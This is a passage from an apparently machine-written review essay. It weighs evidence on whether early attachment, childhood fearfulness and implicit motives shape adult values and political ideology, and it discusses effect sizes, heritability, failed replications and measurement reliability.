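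In these studies, $A(0)$ is the first score the researchers collected. The results suggest that people tend to drift back towards their own level after an upset. That level may have formed in infancy, but it may also have formed at age eight or, for the mothers, at 20.

Even in a study that begins at birth, researchers can mistake the effect of a cause that is still present for a lasting effect of infancy. Suppose a mother is equally warm when her child is one, five, ten and fifteen. Her warmth would raise the child's security each year, so the infant's score would still predict later scores even if nothing of the infant's working model remained. A stable temperament would have the same effect. If the equation were fitted to such data, the estimate of $p$ would include both effects.

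### From childhood to the late twenties

The most detailed recent evidence on early care comes from Dugan, Kunkel and colleagues (2025), in *A Prospective Longitudinal Study of the Associations Between Childhood and Adolescent Interpersonal Experiences*. They used an American project that enrolled 1,364 babies in 1991. Researchers filmed the mothers with their children nine times when the children were between six months and 15 years old, and trained raters scored how sensitive each mother was. Mothers also reported on conflict and closeness, and the children later rated their parents' warmth and their own closest friendships. Of the 1,364 children, 705 filled in attachment questionnaires between the ages of 26 and 31, at an average age of 28.6. Dugan and colleagues fixed their main analyses, and had other researchers review the plan, before they looked at the adult attachment data.

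People who had got on better with their mothers tended to be more secure as adults, both in general and with their mothers, fathers, partners and best friends. But the quality of the mother-child relationship explained a median of only 3% of the differences in security across types of relationship. Friendship quality explained more of some differences, including 10% to 11% of those in avoidance towards partners and best friends and 4% of those in anxiety. Relationships with fathers predicted rather little.

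Differences in measurement may explain part of the threefold gap between friends and mothers. Participants rated their own friendships between the ages of about nine and 18 and also filled in the adult questionnaires, so anyone inclined to take a gloomy view of relationships would score badly on both. Outside observers rated the mothers' sensitivity, which avoids this problem. The friendships were also more recent. When participants themselves rated their mothers' warmth and hostility in adolescence, those ratings explained about 6% of differences in attachment to people other than the mother, twice the usual figure for mothers.

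The "early" scores are also averages over much of childhood, centred on about age six for observed sensitivity, ten for conflict and closeness, and 15 for warmth and hostility. The 3% is therefore not an estimate of what infancy alone contributes. Part of it may reflect family circumstances. When Dugan and colleagues controlled for income, the mother's education, race and sex, only five of the ten links between observed sensitivity and adult attachment remained significant, although all the links with mother-child conflict did.

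Explaining 3% of the variance, a correlation of about .17, helps very little in predicting how secure one person will be. Suppose we guess that everyone with better than average early care will be more secure than the average adult, and everyone else less so. If both scores follow a bell curve, we would be right about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. With a measure that explains 11%, we would be right about 61 times.

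Marta's childhood was unusually bad, so we could make a slightly bolder guess about her. If her early care was two standard deviations below average, we should expect her to be about a third of a standard deviation less secure than the average adult, or less secure than roughly 64% of people. But the range of plausible scores around that guess is only about 1.5% narrower than if we knew nothing about her childhood. Imperfect measurement makes the relationship look somewhat weaker than it is, and small average effects can matter to someone planning help for thousands of families, but we still can't infer an adult's character from her upbringing.

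A person's creed is also hard to trace to a single early attachment. Dugan and colleagues note that in earlier research an adult's attachments to different people correlated at only about .20. Someone can be at ease with a husband and wary of a mother. If people do transfer their expectations of caregivers to a church or a party, it isn't obvious which set they transfer.

### The worldview as a caregiver by proxy

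Hart, Shaver and Goldenberg (2005), in *Attachment, Self-Esteem, Worldviews, and Terror Management*, explain how the need for a caregiver might become attached to a doctrine. In their account, a frightened infant at first has only the caregiver to turn to. Once the child can move about and get into trouble, the caregiver begins to approve of some behavior and disapprove of other behavior. The child comes to connect approval with love and safety, and disapproval with losing them, so self-esteem begins as the reassurance of feeling like a good child.

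What parents approve of comes largely from their culture. As the child enters a wider world of teachers and friends, living up to the culture's standards provides the safety that pleasing a parent used to provide. The child also begins to understand death, and finds answers about it in the culture. By now the culture's worldview is a source of safety in its own right, which Hart and colleagues call "a caregiver by proxy".

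On this view, close relationships, self-esteem and worldview form a single security system whose parts can substitute for each other. Damage to one should make a person rely more on the others. Hart and colleagues tested this prediction in four experiments with students at the University of California, Davis.

| Study | People | Threat | Response measured | Who responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131 | Writing about a breakup or one's own death | Opinion of an author who praised America | Mainly people high in attachment anxiety |
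| 2 | 239 | The same | Claiming to have the traits one values | Nearly everyone, but after the breakup task mainly avoidant people did so for independence |
| 3 | 120 | Reading two attacks on America | Wish for closeness in an ideal romance | Fearful people wanted more, dismissing people less |
| 4 | 179 | Failing an impossible word puzzle | The same | The same |

The first study bears most directly on ideology. Among students who had written about television, the neutral topic, anxious students thought less of the pro-American author than other students did. Anxious students who had written about a breakup thought more highly of the author, much like those who had written about death. The threat seems to have raised their patriotism to roughly the level that less anxious students showed all along, rather than above it. Students' opinions of an author who criticised America did not change.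 Hart and colleagues suggest that students on a diverse and liberal campus felt they ought to tolerate the critic.

If these results are right, they point to two kinds of persistence, support and selection. A lonely thought that makes someone more patriotic suggests support, at least for a few minutes. People also seem to differ in where they look for safety, which suggests selection. Anxious people felt closer to their country, while avoidant people dwelt on their own independence. This contrast fits six earlier studies that Mikulincer and Shaver describe, in which anxious people overestimated how much others shared their traits and opinions, and avoidant people underestimated it. An anxious person might find a creed more comforting if many others hold it, and an avoidant person might prefer one that sets them apart. None of the four experiments offered people a choice of creeds, so this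 is a guess.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the results themselves. The first study had about 44 people in each group, and its main findings concern differences between anxious and less anxious people within those groups, which are harder to detect than an average effect. In the third study, the key result only just reached significance (p = .04). The corresponding result in the fourth study was stronger (p = .005), which is reassuring because Hart and colleagues had predicted the pattern by then. But the first study used nearly the same task as Many Labs 4, which found no effect of death reminders.

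The theory also fits opposite results rather easily, since a fearful person who wants more closeness after a threat and a dismissing person who wants less both count as defending themselves. Hart and colleagues predicted the dismissing response but had no firm prediction for fearful people until they had seen the results of the third study. Secure and preoccupied people already wanted nearly as much closeness as the scale allowed, so the experiments could not show whether a threat would have increased it.

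The most important limitation for the layered picture is that all four experiments tested adults on a single occasion. They can show that thoughts of separation and feelings about a country affect each other in adults, but not that the country took over from a parent at some point in childhood. To show that, researchers would have to follow children and check whether those with less reliable caregivers came to lean on a worldview earlier or more heavily than others, and whether they leaned on it less when their relationships improved.

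### Reminders of security

Researchers can learn more about whether a conviction rests on an unmet need by satisfying the need than by threatening it. Attachment researchers have tried to do this for a few minutes at a time with a technique called security priming. For example, they ask people to picture the face of someone who supports them, or flash a comforting word on a screen too briefly to notice. The technique can affect feelings about things that have nothing to do with relationships. In one experiment that Mikulincer and Shaver report, people liked unfamiliar Chinese characters more after a researcher subliminally showed them the names of people who made them feel secure.

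*Attachment Theory and Concern for Others' Welfare* (2003) applied security priming to values. People primed with security gave more weight to "self-transcendence" values, Schwartz's term for benevolence and universalism together. So did people who were less avoidant to begin with. Changes in mood did not explain either result.

This evidence about support is indirect. Security, conformity and tradition are the values that most resemble a frightened person's, and Schwartz's arrangement does not place them directly opposite self-transcendence. If people held to tradition because they felt unsafe, the clearest sign would be that tradition mattered less to them after they felt safe. An increase in concern for others fits just as well with the idea that people have more attention to spare when they aren't worrying about themselves.

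*Attachment theory and intergroup bias* (Mikulincer and Shaver, 2001) reports five studies in which people judged members of groups other than their own. Priming people with a sense of security made their judgements less negative than either a neutral task or one that only put them in a good mood. The effect did not depend on their usual attachment style. The last two studies also tested how security priming worked when people's self-esteem or worldview was threatened. If hostility to outsiders is partly a way of protecting a worldview, it should fall when people already feel protected, and these results suggest that it does.

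The effect occurred regardless of attachment style, which suggests that someone like Marta, who had an insecure childhood, can still respond to reassurance. But a few minutes of reassurance are a poor substitute for having the need met. A person's opinion of outsiders is also different from their creed, so Marta could become kinder to people who break their promises and still be just as sure that they were wrong.

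It is unclear how far to trust these findings, because they date from before the large replications, when the effects of death reminders looked at least as dependable. Security priming lacks some of that research's weaknesses. Its effects did not rely on comparison with a single neutral task, and Mikulincer and Shaver cite two studies by terror management researchers in which thinking about an accepting person made people less inclined to flatter themselves or make excuses. But those studies concerned self-esteem and come from the same few years.

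Surveys provide some support for the caregiver-by-proxy account. Among 717 university students, secure people gave more weight to self-transcendence and self-direction, and insecure people gave more weight to conservation values, which is close to what the account predicts. However, the same pattern could arise if strict families make children both insecure and traditional, without either trait causing the other. The experiments are meant to rule that out, so their reliability matters a great deal. A convincing test would fix its analysis in advance, use several hundred people per group, measure tradition and conformity as well as benevolence, and repeat those measures some weeks later.

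Even if security affects values, early care may contribute very little to convictions. If it acts only through adult attachment, then in a simple linear model its correlation with conviction is the correlation between early care and adult attachment multiplied by the correlation between adult attachment and conviction. Dugan's 3% gives .17 for the first, and a generous estimate for the second is .30. The product is about .05, so early care would account for about a quarter of 1% of the differences in conviction between people. The figure would be higher for a more precise measure of early care, and early care might also act by other routes. For instance, warm parents may teach different doctrines from cold ones, but in that case the child inherits a doctrine rather than an unmet need.

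It is also uncertain whether the care itself has an effect. Dugan and colleagues studied one child per family, so they could not separate the effects of upbringing from those of genes. A baby who frightens easily may be hard to soothe and may wear its mother out. Twenty-nine years later, the same person may worry about being abandoned and like firm rules. The mother's impatience would then predict the adult's relationships, and perhaps the adult's politics, without having caused either.

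## Childhood temperament and adult political ideology

Some children frighten more easily than others from an early age. Psychologists call early, partly inborn differences in emotion, activity and attention temperament. If a fearful temperament makes people more likely to adopt some political views than others, that would be selection. The most useful evidence comes from studies that measured children's fear before they had political views. In American studies, fearful children became slightly more conservative adults, but much larger British studies found no such link.

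### Two theories of the link

Jost, Glaser and colleagues (2003) give the best-known reason to expect a link between childhood temperament and adult ideology. In *Political conservatism as motivated social cognition*, they argue that conservatism consists at its core of resisting change and justifying inequality, and that people adopt it partly to manage uncertainty and threat. A familiar social order is predictable, which should appeal most to people who find the world frightening. The theory concerns adults, but it suggests that fearful children should become more conservative as they grow up.

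The 2003 review covered 88 samples, and its strongest result was a correlation of .50 between conservatism and anxiety about death. However, Jost, Stern and colleagues (2017) reviewed 134 samples with almost 370,000 people in *The Politics of Fear* and found no reliable association between conservatism and fear of death. Reminders of death had a small effect (r = .08 to .13), but those experiments are part of a literature that has replicated poorly.

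Jeff Greenberg, one of the founders of terror management theory, objected to Jost's account from the start. In *Psychological Motives and Political Orientation*, Greenberg and Jonas argue that left-wing ideologies can also relieve fear and uncertainty, citing the history and doctrines of communism. If so, fear may draw people to whatever doctrine is strict or dominant where they live, and researchers who compare left and right in only one country could miss the effect or misinterpret it.

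John Duckitt's 2001 theory divides ideology into two attitudes, right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* defines the first as a preference for a traditional society with strong authorities and the second as a preference for a hierarchy of groups. In Duckitt's account, strict and punitive parents tend to raise conformists, who come to see the world as dangerous and want authorities to keep order. Cold parents tend to raise tough-minded people, who see the world as a competitive jungle and want their own group to win. Duckitt calls this a "dual-process" theory because it has two routes from childhood to ideology. It is unrelated to the dual-process theories that distinguish fast, automatic judgement from slow reasoning.

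Danger affects only one of Duckitt's routes to political ideology, so a single left-right scale could hide its effect. Researchers should measure authoritarian attitudes separately.

### Following children into adulthood

The psychologists Jack and Jeanne Block began the earliest of these studies between 1969 and 1971 at two nursery schools in Berkeley, California. Three teachers rated each child at age three, and three different teachers did so at age four. Jost recounts in *Political tribes are predictable* that 95 of the original 128 children answered questions about politics at 23. Those whom the teachers had found anxious and guilty gave more conservative answers, while those found self-reliant and resourceful gave more liberal ones. The Blocks published the result in 2006.

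The sample was poor for studying conservatives because, as the Blocks acknowledged, few participants leaned that way. *You Can't Tell a Conservative Without a Score Card*, a series of blog posts from the time, argues that the study mostly separated liberals from moderates. Jack Block replied that this was irrelevant because he had compared people within the sample. That is a fair defence of the claim that anxious children in Berkeley became less liberal than their classmates, but it does not show that anxious children elsewhere become conservatives. In a very liberal town, a child from a more traditional family might also be anxious because they did not fit in. The teachers did describe the boys who later leaned right as sensitive to being different.

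The sample was also small. The Blocks analysed 49 girls and 46 boys separately, and in groups of that size a correlation must reach nearly .30 to be statistically significant. Lewis objects in *Early-Childhood Conduct Problems Predict Economic and Political Discontent in Adulthood* that the Blocks' results did not meet the usual 5% threshold.

The next two studies drew on the same American project that Dugan and colleagues used to study attachment. In *Developmental Antecedents of Political Ideology* (2012), Chris Fraley and three colleagues used mothers' ratings of their children at four and a half on such things as fear of the dark. At 18, 708 of the children filled in a 28-item questionnaire on topics such as abortion, censorship and the death penalty. A child one standard deviation more fearful than average was 0.08 standard deviations more conservative at 18, after controls for sex,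 ethnicity, cognitive ability and family background. Children who concentrated well were less conservative (−0.13), as were restless children (−0.11).

Wegemer and Vandell (2020), in *Parenting, Temperament, and Attachment Security as Antecedents of Political Orientation*, followed the same cohort to age 26. Of the 814 people who answered the survey, 652 placed themselves on a scale from very conservative to very liberal. The coefficient for early fear was 0.10, but fear did not predict support for either party, and its simple correlation with conservatism (.08) was not significant. Many mothers had never rated their child's fear, so the researchers estimated the missing scores statistically.

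Attachment seemed to matter more. Children who were anxiously attached at three were 0.24 standard deviations more conservative at 26 than secure children, while avoidant children were 0.53 less conservative. The result for anxious children fits the caregiver-by-proxy account, in which anxious people look to a group or tradition for safety. The difference for avoidant children is large but less dependable, because only about 38 of them took part at 26. Anxious attachment and fearful temperament were unrelated, and each predicted conservatism when the other was held constant.

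Lewis used two British studies that each enrolled about 17,000 babies in a single week, one in 1958 and the other in 1970. Parents rated their children's anxiety, conduct problems and hyperactivity at age seven in the first study and age five in the second. In their early thirties, more than 8,000 people in each cohort answered questions about politics. Anxious children did not grow up to be more conservative. Lewis measured authoritarianism separately, as Duckitt's theory recommends, and anxiety did not predict it either (−0.01 in both cohorts).

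The table shows the change in conservatism, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in childhood fear or anxiety, after applying each study's controls. Lewis's figures are for social conservatism.

| Study | People | Who rated the child, and when | Age at political survey | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block and Block | 95 | Teachers, at 3 and 4 | 23 | Positive, but very imprecise |
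| *Developmental Antecedents* | 708 | Mothers, at 4½ | 18 | 0.08 |
| Wegemer and Vandell | 652 | Mothers, at 4½ | 26 | 0.10 |
| Lewis, born 1970 | 8,029 | Parents, at 5 | 30 | 0.00 |
| Lewis, born 1958 | 8,312 | Parents, at 7 | 33 | 0.00 |

These are fewer independent tests than they appear. The American studies at 18 and 26 share a cohort, so the second mainly shows that the pattern lasted eight years. Fasching, Arceneaux and Bakker (2024), in *Inconsistent and very weak evidence for a direct association*, analyzed the British cohorts again, using ideology at ages 16, 26 and 42, and found mostly strong support for the hypothesis of no link. Kara-Yakoubian (2023), in *Childhood personality might not predict political ideology in adulthood*, reports that Fasching and colleagues settled their plan for the 1970 cohort in advance.

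Lewis considers several reasons for the disagreement. The questionnaires differ, though not obviously by much. The Americans were younger, at an age when political views are still changing. Fear may also matter more in some countries than in others, or the American results may be partly due to chance. Bakker doubts that the difference between the countries explains the disagreement.

The results conflict less than the headlines suggest. The American estimate of 0.10 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.18, and the two British intervals are −0.06 to 0.06 and −0.04 to 0.04. A true effect of 0.03 would fit all three, but it would account for only about 0.1% of the variation in conservatism between people, which is too little to notice in a life like Marta's.

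The British children who fought, stole or disobeyed grew up less conservative on economic questions and more distrustful of politics. Lewis combines these attitudes as "economic/political discontent", which childhood misbehaviour predicted with coefficients of 0.08 in the 1970 cohort and 0.17 in the 1958 cohort. Part of the effect ran through education and social class. A badly behaved child tends to leave school with fewer qualifications and get a worse job, and someone in a worse job has more reason to favour redistribution. In that case, an early disposition influences politics by changing a person's circumstances, even if the disposition itself does not persist.

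### Genes, parents and places

Even a dependable correlation between early fear and later conservatism would not show that the fear did the work. The same genes might influence both. Researchers estimate the influence of genes by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of those that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments, the share of the differences due to genes is roughly

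$$h^2 \approx 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

where each $r$ is the correlation between twins' attitudes. If the correlations were .60 and .43, for example, the estimate would be .34. That is close to the figure of about a third that Arceneaux, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *A critical evaluation and research agenda for the study of psychological dispositions*, cite for political attitudes. The estimate would be too high if identical twins influence each other's politics more than fraternal twins do. It would be too low if parents choose partners with similar politics, because fraternal twins would then share more than half of the relevant genes.

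Hatemi and Verhulst (2015), in *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits*, report that shared genes account for most of the overlap between personality and politics, but that most of the genetic influence on attitudes is unrelated to the personality traits researchers have measured. Inherited fear therefore does not explain the full third of the differences in attitudes that is due to genes. Lindon Eaves and colleagues found in 1997 that before the age of 20, identical twins were no more alike in conservatism than fraternal twins, so genes are a more plausible explanation of the American results at 26 than of those at 18.

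Parents may pass on a nervous temperament and a set of political opinions separately. Neither American study had data on the parents' politics, a serious gap. The nearest substitute is a questionnaire that mothers filled in when their babies were a month old, with statements such as "children should not question the authority of their parents". Mothers' agreement with such statements predicted their children's conservatism at 26 with a coefficient of 0.18, nearly twice the coefficient for fear. Mothers who agreed also rated their children as slightly more fearful (r = .11). Some of these mothers may have taught their children conservative views, and some may have been quicker to see fear in a child.

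Birthplace also correlated with ideology in Wegemer and Vandell's data. Being born in Morganton, in rural North Carolina, correlated .23 with conservatism, and being born in Seattle correlated −.13. Both correlations are stronger than the one for fear. The researchers controlled for birthplace, but did not account for the possibility that fear relates to ideology differently in different places. A timid child in Morganton might adopt the local conservatism and a timid child in Seattle the local liberalism. Both would be clinging to what the people around them believe, as Greenberg's objection suggests, but averaging across the study's ten towns would hide this pattern.

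### Measuring reactions to threat

Questionnaires cannot easily capture motives that people act on without putting them into words. In 2008, Douglas Oxley and colleagues seemed to have found a way around this by measuring physiological responses such as skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. They reported that conservatives reacted more strongly than liberals to threatening stimuli, which suggested that political differences rest on involuntary bodily reactions.

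Other researchers have not been able to reproduce this result. Arceneaux and colleagues describe a 2020 replication that used the same stimuli and procedures, followed a plan fixed in advance, and found no sign that conservatives react more strongly. At least four other attempts also failed. John Hibbing, a prominent advocate of the original claim, conceded in 2023 that these failures raise questions about whether people on the right are generally more fearful.

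Early findings from behavioural tests have also failed to replicate. In a game called BeanFest, players decide whether to accept unfamiliar beans, some of which win points while others lose them. A study of 58 students found that conservatives played more cautiously. Another, of 119 students, found that conservatives paid more attention to angry faces. Johnston and Madson repeated both studies in 2022, in a project with 4,689 people, and found strong evidence of no difference. One brain finding was partly replicated. In a large Dutch sample, conservatism had a weak positive correlation with the size of the amygdala, a region involved in fear, but no correlation was found for the other regions that earlier studies had identified.

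What remains is mostly a small correlation between what adults report about their personality and what they report about their politics. A review of 313 samples that Arceneaux and colleagues discuss found an association of about .16 between conservatism and rigidity when people described their own rigidity, but only .07 when researchers tested it. Some questionnaires also ask about nearly the same thing twice. The conservatism scale of Wilson and Patterson, which the American researchers used at 18, has versions with items on jazz and modern art, meant to pick up a dislike of uncertainty. Fear and conservatism will naturally correlate if the measure of conservatism is partly a measure of fear. (At 26 the participants simply placed themselves on a political scale, which avoids this problem.)

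People may also adjust how they describe themselves to fit their politics. In the studies that find influence in both directions, politics affects self-reported personality about as much as personality affects politics. Four-year-olds don't yet have political views to fit, so the childhood studies are useful despite their weaknesses.

The kind of threat also matters. Arceneaux and colleagues cite research in which conservatives felt more threatened by terrorism and immigration, and liberals by pollution, corporate misconduct and a lack of health care. After the 2017 terrorist attack in Manchester, support for the Conservative prime minister Theresa May fell. People on both sides probably have fears, which their politics helps determine.

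### Whether adults' opinions move

If fear continues to guide a person's politics, a lasting change in fear should change their opinions. Hatemi and Verhulst tested a version of this with Australian twins and their siblings, surveying 7,610 adults in 1980 and 5,904 of them again about ten years later. People whose tough-mindedness (a trait that includes impulsiveness and risk-taking) had risen by one standard deviation were only about 0.07 standard deviations more conservative. Changes in a second trait, the tendency to present oneself favourably, made no difference.

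This counts against support, but only for the traits they examined. They did not test whether changes in anxiety went with changes in politics. Temperament could still shape opinions early and then stop mattering, which would be origin only.

Adults' opinions were very stable. Social attitudes at the two surveys correlated .82 and religious attitudes .84, although many participants had married, divorced, had children or changed jobs in between. In a younger group, first surveyed at 16 to 19, the ten-year correlation for social attitudes was only .52. If temperament shapes these attitudes, it therefore has the most opportunity to do so before the mid-twenties.

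Two surveys cannot show whether the changes that do occur are lasting. The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey devised a test in 2020 that needs three. Suppose a woman's support for some policy is 4 out of 5 in the first survey and 2 in the second. If she has really changed her mind, her next answer should be near 2, and the first answer tells us nothing more. If she has a settled view around 3 and her answers merely wobble, the first answer is as good a guide as the second. In symbols,

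$$E(y_3) = a + b\,[\phi\,y_2 + (1-\phi)\,y_1]$$

where $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are her three answers, $a$ and $b$ are constants, and $\phi$ is 1 if changes last and 0.5 if people return to a settled level. Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to well over a hundred questions from an American survey. Most fitted the settled pattern, and the exceptions included opinions on gay rights, where public debate had been intense. Philipp Lersch, who used longer-running surveys from several countries, reported in 2023 that lasting change does continue through adult life, though it is usually modest.

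The settled pattern resembles the prototype model of attachment, in which people return to their own level of security after a disruption, and in both cases stability alone doesn't show what causes it. A steady level of fear could keep someone's political opinions stable, but so could having the same friends, church and newspaper, or the person may have made up their mind. Someone whose fearfulness had fallen permanently, perhaps after successful treatment for anxiety, would be more informative than someone whose fear and politics had both stayed the same for thirty years.

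## Implicit motives, stated values and dual-process models

Much of the research on temperament and politics relies on questionnaires in which people describe themselves or their children. The psychologist David McClelland doubted that people could report their own motives this way. Schultheiss and Brunstein (2010), in *Introduction*, trace this doubt to his youth, when he noticed how little people's behavior during the week matched the values they professed in church on Sundays. His theory is probably the closest in psychology to the layered picture, because it holds that felt motives form before speech and stated ones form later, through language. There is reasonable evidence that the two kinds of motive differ, but much less evidence that the early kind shapes the later kind.

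### Two kinds of motive

McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger set out the theory in 1989 in *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?*, which Smith (1992) reprinted in a handbook. An implicit motive is one that psychologists infer from what a person spontaneously writes or does. Most research concerns three: achievement (the pleasure of mastering something difficult), affiliation (the pleasure of warm relations with others) and power (the pleasure of having an effect on people). An explicit motive is one that people attribute to themselves, for example by agreeing that they enjoy difficult work.

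In this theory, a baby finds that some situations repeatedly bring pleasure and others distress, and learns to seek the first kind and avoid the second. Because the child had no words for these experiences, the adult finds the resulting implicit motive hard to describe. Explicit motives come later, when parents and others tell the child what is worth pursuing. Thrash and Elliot (2002), in *Implicit and Self-Attributed Achievement Motives*, point out that McClelland's group did not think implicit motives were strictly unconscious, because people could discover them through rigorous self-examination.

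The two kinds of motive also predict different behavior. In a 1955 experiment by Richard deCharms, McClelland and others, people with a stronger implicit achievement motive were better at unscrambling words, while the value people said they placed on achievement predicted which traits they ascribed to another person. Neither measure predicted the other outcome. In a more recent study described in *Implicit Motives* (Schultheiss and Köllner, 2021), researchers filmed people talking to an experimenter. The implicit affiliation motive predicted friendly behavior such as smiling, while the explicit one predicted friendly talk. Schultheiss and Köllner suggest, as a rough rule, that implicit motives predict performance and nonverbal behavior, and explicit motives predict choices, judgements and declarations.

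That fits poorly with the layered picture, because an ideology consists largely of judgements and declarations. If the rule is right, implicit motives should predict what people believe rather poorly.

Implicit motives might still affect how much energy people put into a belief. In experiments that Schultheiss and Köllner describe, participants received a goal in words, such as influencing somebody. Their implicit motives predicted their commitment to the goal only if they first pictured themselves pursuing it. Perhaps rituals, stories and marches engage implicit motives in the same way, by turning a creed into something people can see and feel, but none of these experiments tested that.

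### The picture-story measure

McClelland and John Atkinson began by studying hunger. In 1948 they showed pictures suggestive of food to people who had fasted for 16 hours and to people who had just eaten breakfast, and asked them to write stories about what they saw. Only the hungry people wrote about getting food and going without it. The researchers reasoned that if a need affects the stories people invent, the stories can reveal the need.

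They soon replaced hunger with achievement, which they thought mattered more to success in life, but kept the method. In the modern version, people look briefly at each of four to eight pictures, such as a ship's captain talking to a passenger, and then spend about five minutes writing a story about it. Trained coders count the passages that fit each motive. For example, a passage in which the captain is sorry the passenger is leaving and hopes they will stay friends would count towards affiliation, while one in which the captain warns the passenger who is in charge would count towards power.

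Psychologists developed the scoring rules by arousing a motive in some people and comparing their stories with other people's. Later they used films to arouse the motive, including an excerpt from *The Godfather Part II* for power and a documentary about Mother Teresa for affiliation. Someone who writes stories like those of the people whose motive was aroused, but without any prompting, presumably already has a strong motive.

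The three standard implicit motives only partly match the visceral motives in the layered account of value formation. Affiliation resembles the infant's need for a caregiver, but achievement and power have little to do with fear or disgust, and the standard scoring does not cover the fear of death.

### Whether the two kinds of motive agree

Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, pooled 56 samples with 6,151 people. The average correlation between the picture-story measure and self-report was .095, or .130 after correction for measurement error (95% confidence interval .077 to .183). A correlation of .130 means the two measures share less than 2% of their variance. The corrected correlations were .14 for achievement, .12 for affiliation and .04 for power, and the one for power could easily be zero. Agreement was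 no closer in older samples than in younger ones, though this estimate was very imprecise.

Critics have an obvious objection: the picture-story measure may simply be bad. Measurement error pulls a correlation towards zero, according to the formula

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect measurement. Köllner and Schultheiss used average reliabilities of .857 for the stories and .747 for the questionnaires. The square root of their product is .80, so a true correlation of .119 would appear as .095. (Their own figure is slightly higher because they corrected each correlation separately.)

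However, .857 measures how well two coders agree about the same stories. They could agree perfectly even if the same people would have written quite different stories the next day. According to Schultheiss and Köllner, people's scores correlate .71 with their own scores a day later, .60 after a week, .52 after a month and only .37 after a year. The table shows what the observed .095 would mean under less generous assumptions.

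| Reliability of the picture-story measure | Basis | Implied true correlation |
|---|---|---|
| .857 | Agreement between coders | .12 |
| .60 | Retest after a week | .14 |
| .37 | Retest after a year | .18 |
| .05 | Hypothetical, nearly pure noise | .49 |

The correlation remains small even with the one-year figure, which probably counts some real change as error. The measure would have to be almost entirely noise to hide a true correlation of about .5, and a measure that noisy could not correlate .71 with itself a day later.

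That reply is good but not conclusive, because people may repeat their earlier stories from memory. In one study listed in *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives* (2018), power scores correlated .61 after about a week when people could write the same stories again, but only .27 when they had to write different ones. Using .27 would raise the implied true correlation to .21, which is still low.

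Critics also complain that a person's scores on different pictures barely agree. Defenders have suggested that a motive subsides once someone has expressed it in a story, but the evidence for this is inconsistent. Their other explanation, that different pictures bring out a motive in different people, is better supported. Someone who writes about power when shown a captain, but not when shown two women in a laboratory, tends to do the same two weeks later.

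Another possibility is that stories and questionnaires disagree because they cover different content. Schultheiss and three colleagues tested this in 2009 with a questionnaire about the same pictures, whose items matched the scoring rules for the stories. It agreed with an ordinary questionnaire but not with the stories. Still, Kerpen (2025), in *Implicit Motives in Childhood and Adolescence*, describes a reviewer who rejected one of her studies because he distrusted the whole method.

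If the defenders are right, the layered picture faces a different problem, because it requires the early motive to influence the later conviction. If someone's need for other people barely predicts how much they claim to value other people, the need may persist without affecting the value, which most resembles residue. Selection and support would ordinarily produce a noticeable correlation, at least where the motive and the value concern the same thing. An implicit motive could still affect a conviction about something else, such as a belief in obedience, but Köllner and Schultheiss compared only motives with matching content.

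The connection may also be stronger in some people than in others. Thrash and Elliot tested 167 American students and found that implicit and explicit scores correlated at .22 for the need to achieve and .29 for the fear of failure. For the need to achieve, the two scores agreed more closely in students who felt that they directed their own lives. Thrash and Elliot suggest that such people consult their feelings as they form their values, while others take their values mainly from the people around them. On that account, Marta would be more likely to have built her philosophy on her early needs if she had thought hard about what she wanted than if she had copied her teachers.

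### Childhood origins and adult change

In 1983 McClelland and Pilon looked for the childhood origins of implicit motives. Other researchers had interviewed a group of mothers about child-rearing when their children were five, and McClelland and Pilon gave those children the picture-story measure 26 or 27 years later. Adults whose mothers had fed them on a schedule and toilet-trained them strictly tended to have a stronger achievement motive. Those whose mothers had not responded to their crying tended to have a stronger affiliation motive, and those whose parents had tolerated aggressive and sexual behavior tended to have a stronger power motive.

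The affiliation result best fits the layered model, since it seems to reflect an unmet need that lasted into adulthood. But parents' use of praise also predicted a stronger affiliation motive, so the motive may develop from warmth as well as neglect.

None of this shows that the motives formed before speech. The mothers described feeding and toilet training from memory, and their tolerance of aggression concerned children who were already five and could talk. Interviews like these also cover many topics, and comparing 50 child-rearing practices with three motives would produce about seven or eight statistically significant links by chance. Parents who keep infants on a strict schedule may also pass on their ambition through their genes, or by pressing their children about homework ten years later.

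More recent evidence also points to later childhood. Kerpen found that authoritarian parenting predicted a weaker power motive as children moved from middle to late childhood, although the result depended on how controlling the children felt their parents were. This fits the 1983 finding about tolerant parents, but in children who have been talking for years.

*Childhood correlates of adult levels of incongruence between implicit and explicit motives* (2011) examines why some people's stated motives fit their implicit ones better than others' do. Its childhood data probably come from the same families, since the children's age and the interval match. The mismatch at about 31 was greater in people whose mothers had strongly suppressed the child's dependent and sexual impulses, been separated from the child in the second year, or felt dominated by the child. If this holds up, a difficult childhood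 may weaken the connection between what a person needs and what they profess. People usually guess the opposite about someone like Marta, that a bad start makes a person's philosophy unusually dependent on old needs.

Implicit motives also change long after childhood. *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives* describes a study in which 62 college-educated women took the picture-story measure twice, 14 years apart. The power motive strengthened in women whose jobs gave them influence over others, such as teachers and psychotherapists, and weakened in the others. Another study followed 48 people for ten years into midlife, and by the end their affiliation motive was stronger and their achievement motive weaker. Findings from other studies conflict on which way motives change with age, and many of those studies are small or old, but the findings agree that a score at 40 can reflect the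 person's job as well as their infancy.

Stated convictions seem to be more stable than implicit motives. The projected correlation between implicit motive scores ten years apart, based on the retest studies, is about .25. Dividing by the one-day correlation of .71 to correct for measurement error raises it to about .35. The social attitudes of the Australian adults in the twin study correlated .82 over a similar period. The measures are very different, so the size of the gap means little, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that changeable opinions rest on a fixed emotional foundation.

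### Haidt's social intuitionist model

McClelland's theory concerns what people want. Dual-process models concern how they judge. These models say that fast, automatic responses and slow, verbal reasoning both contribute to judgement, and many of them give the fast responses the larger part. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt published the best-known model of this kind for morality in 2001. (The philosopher Joshua Greene has used another to argue about which moral theories deserve trust.)

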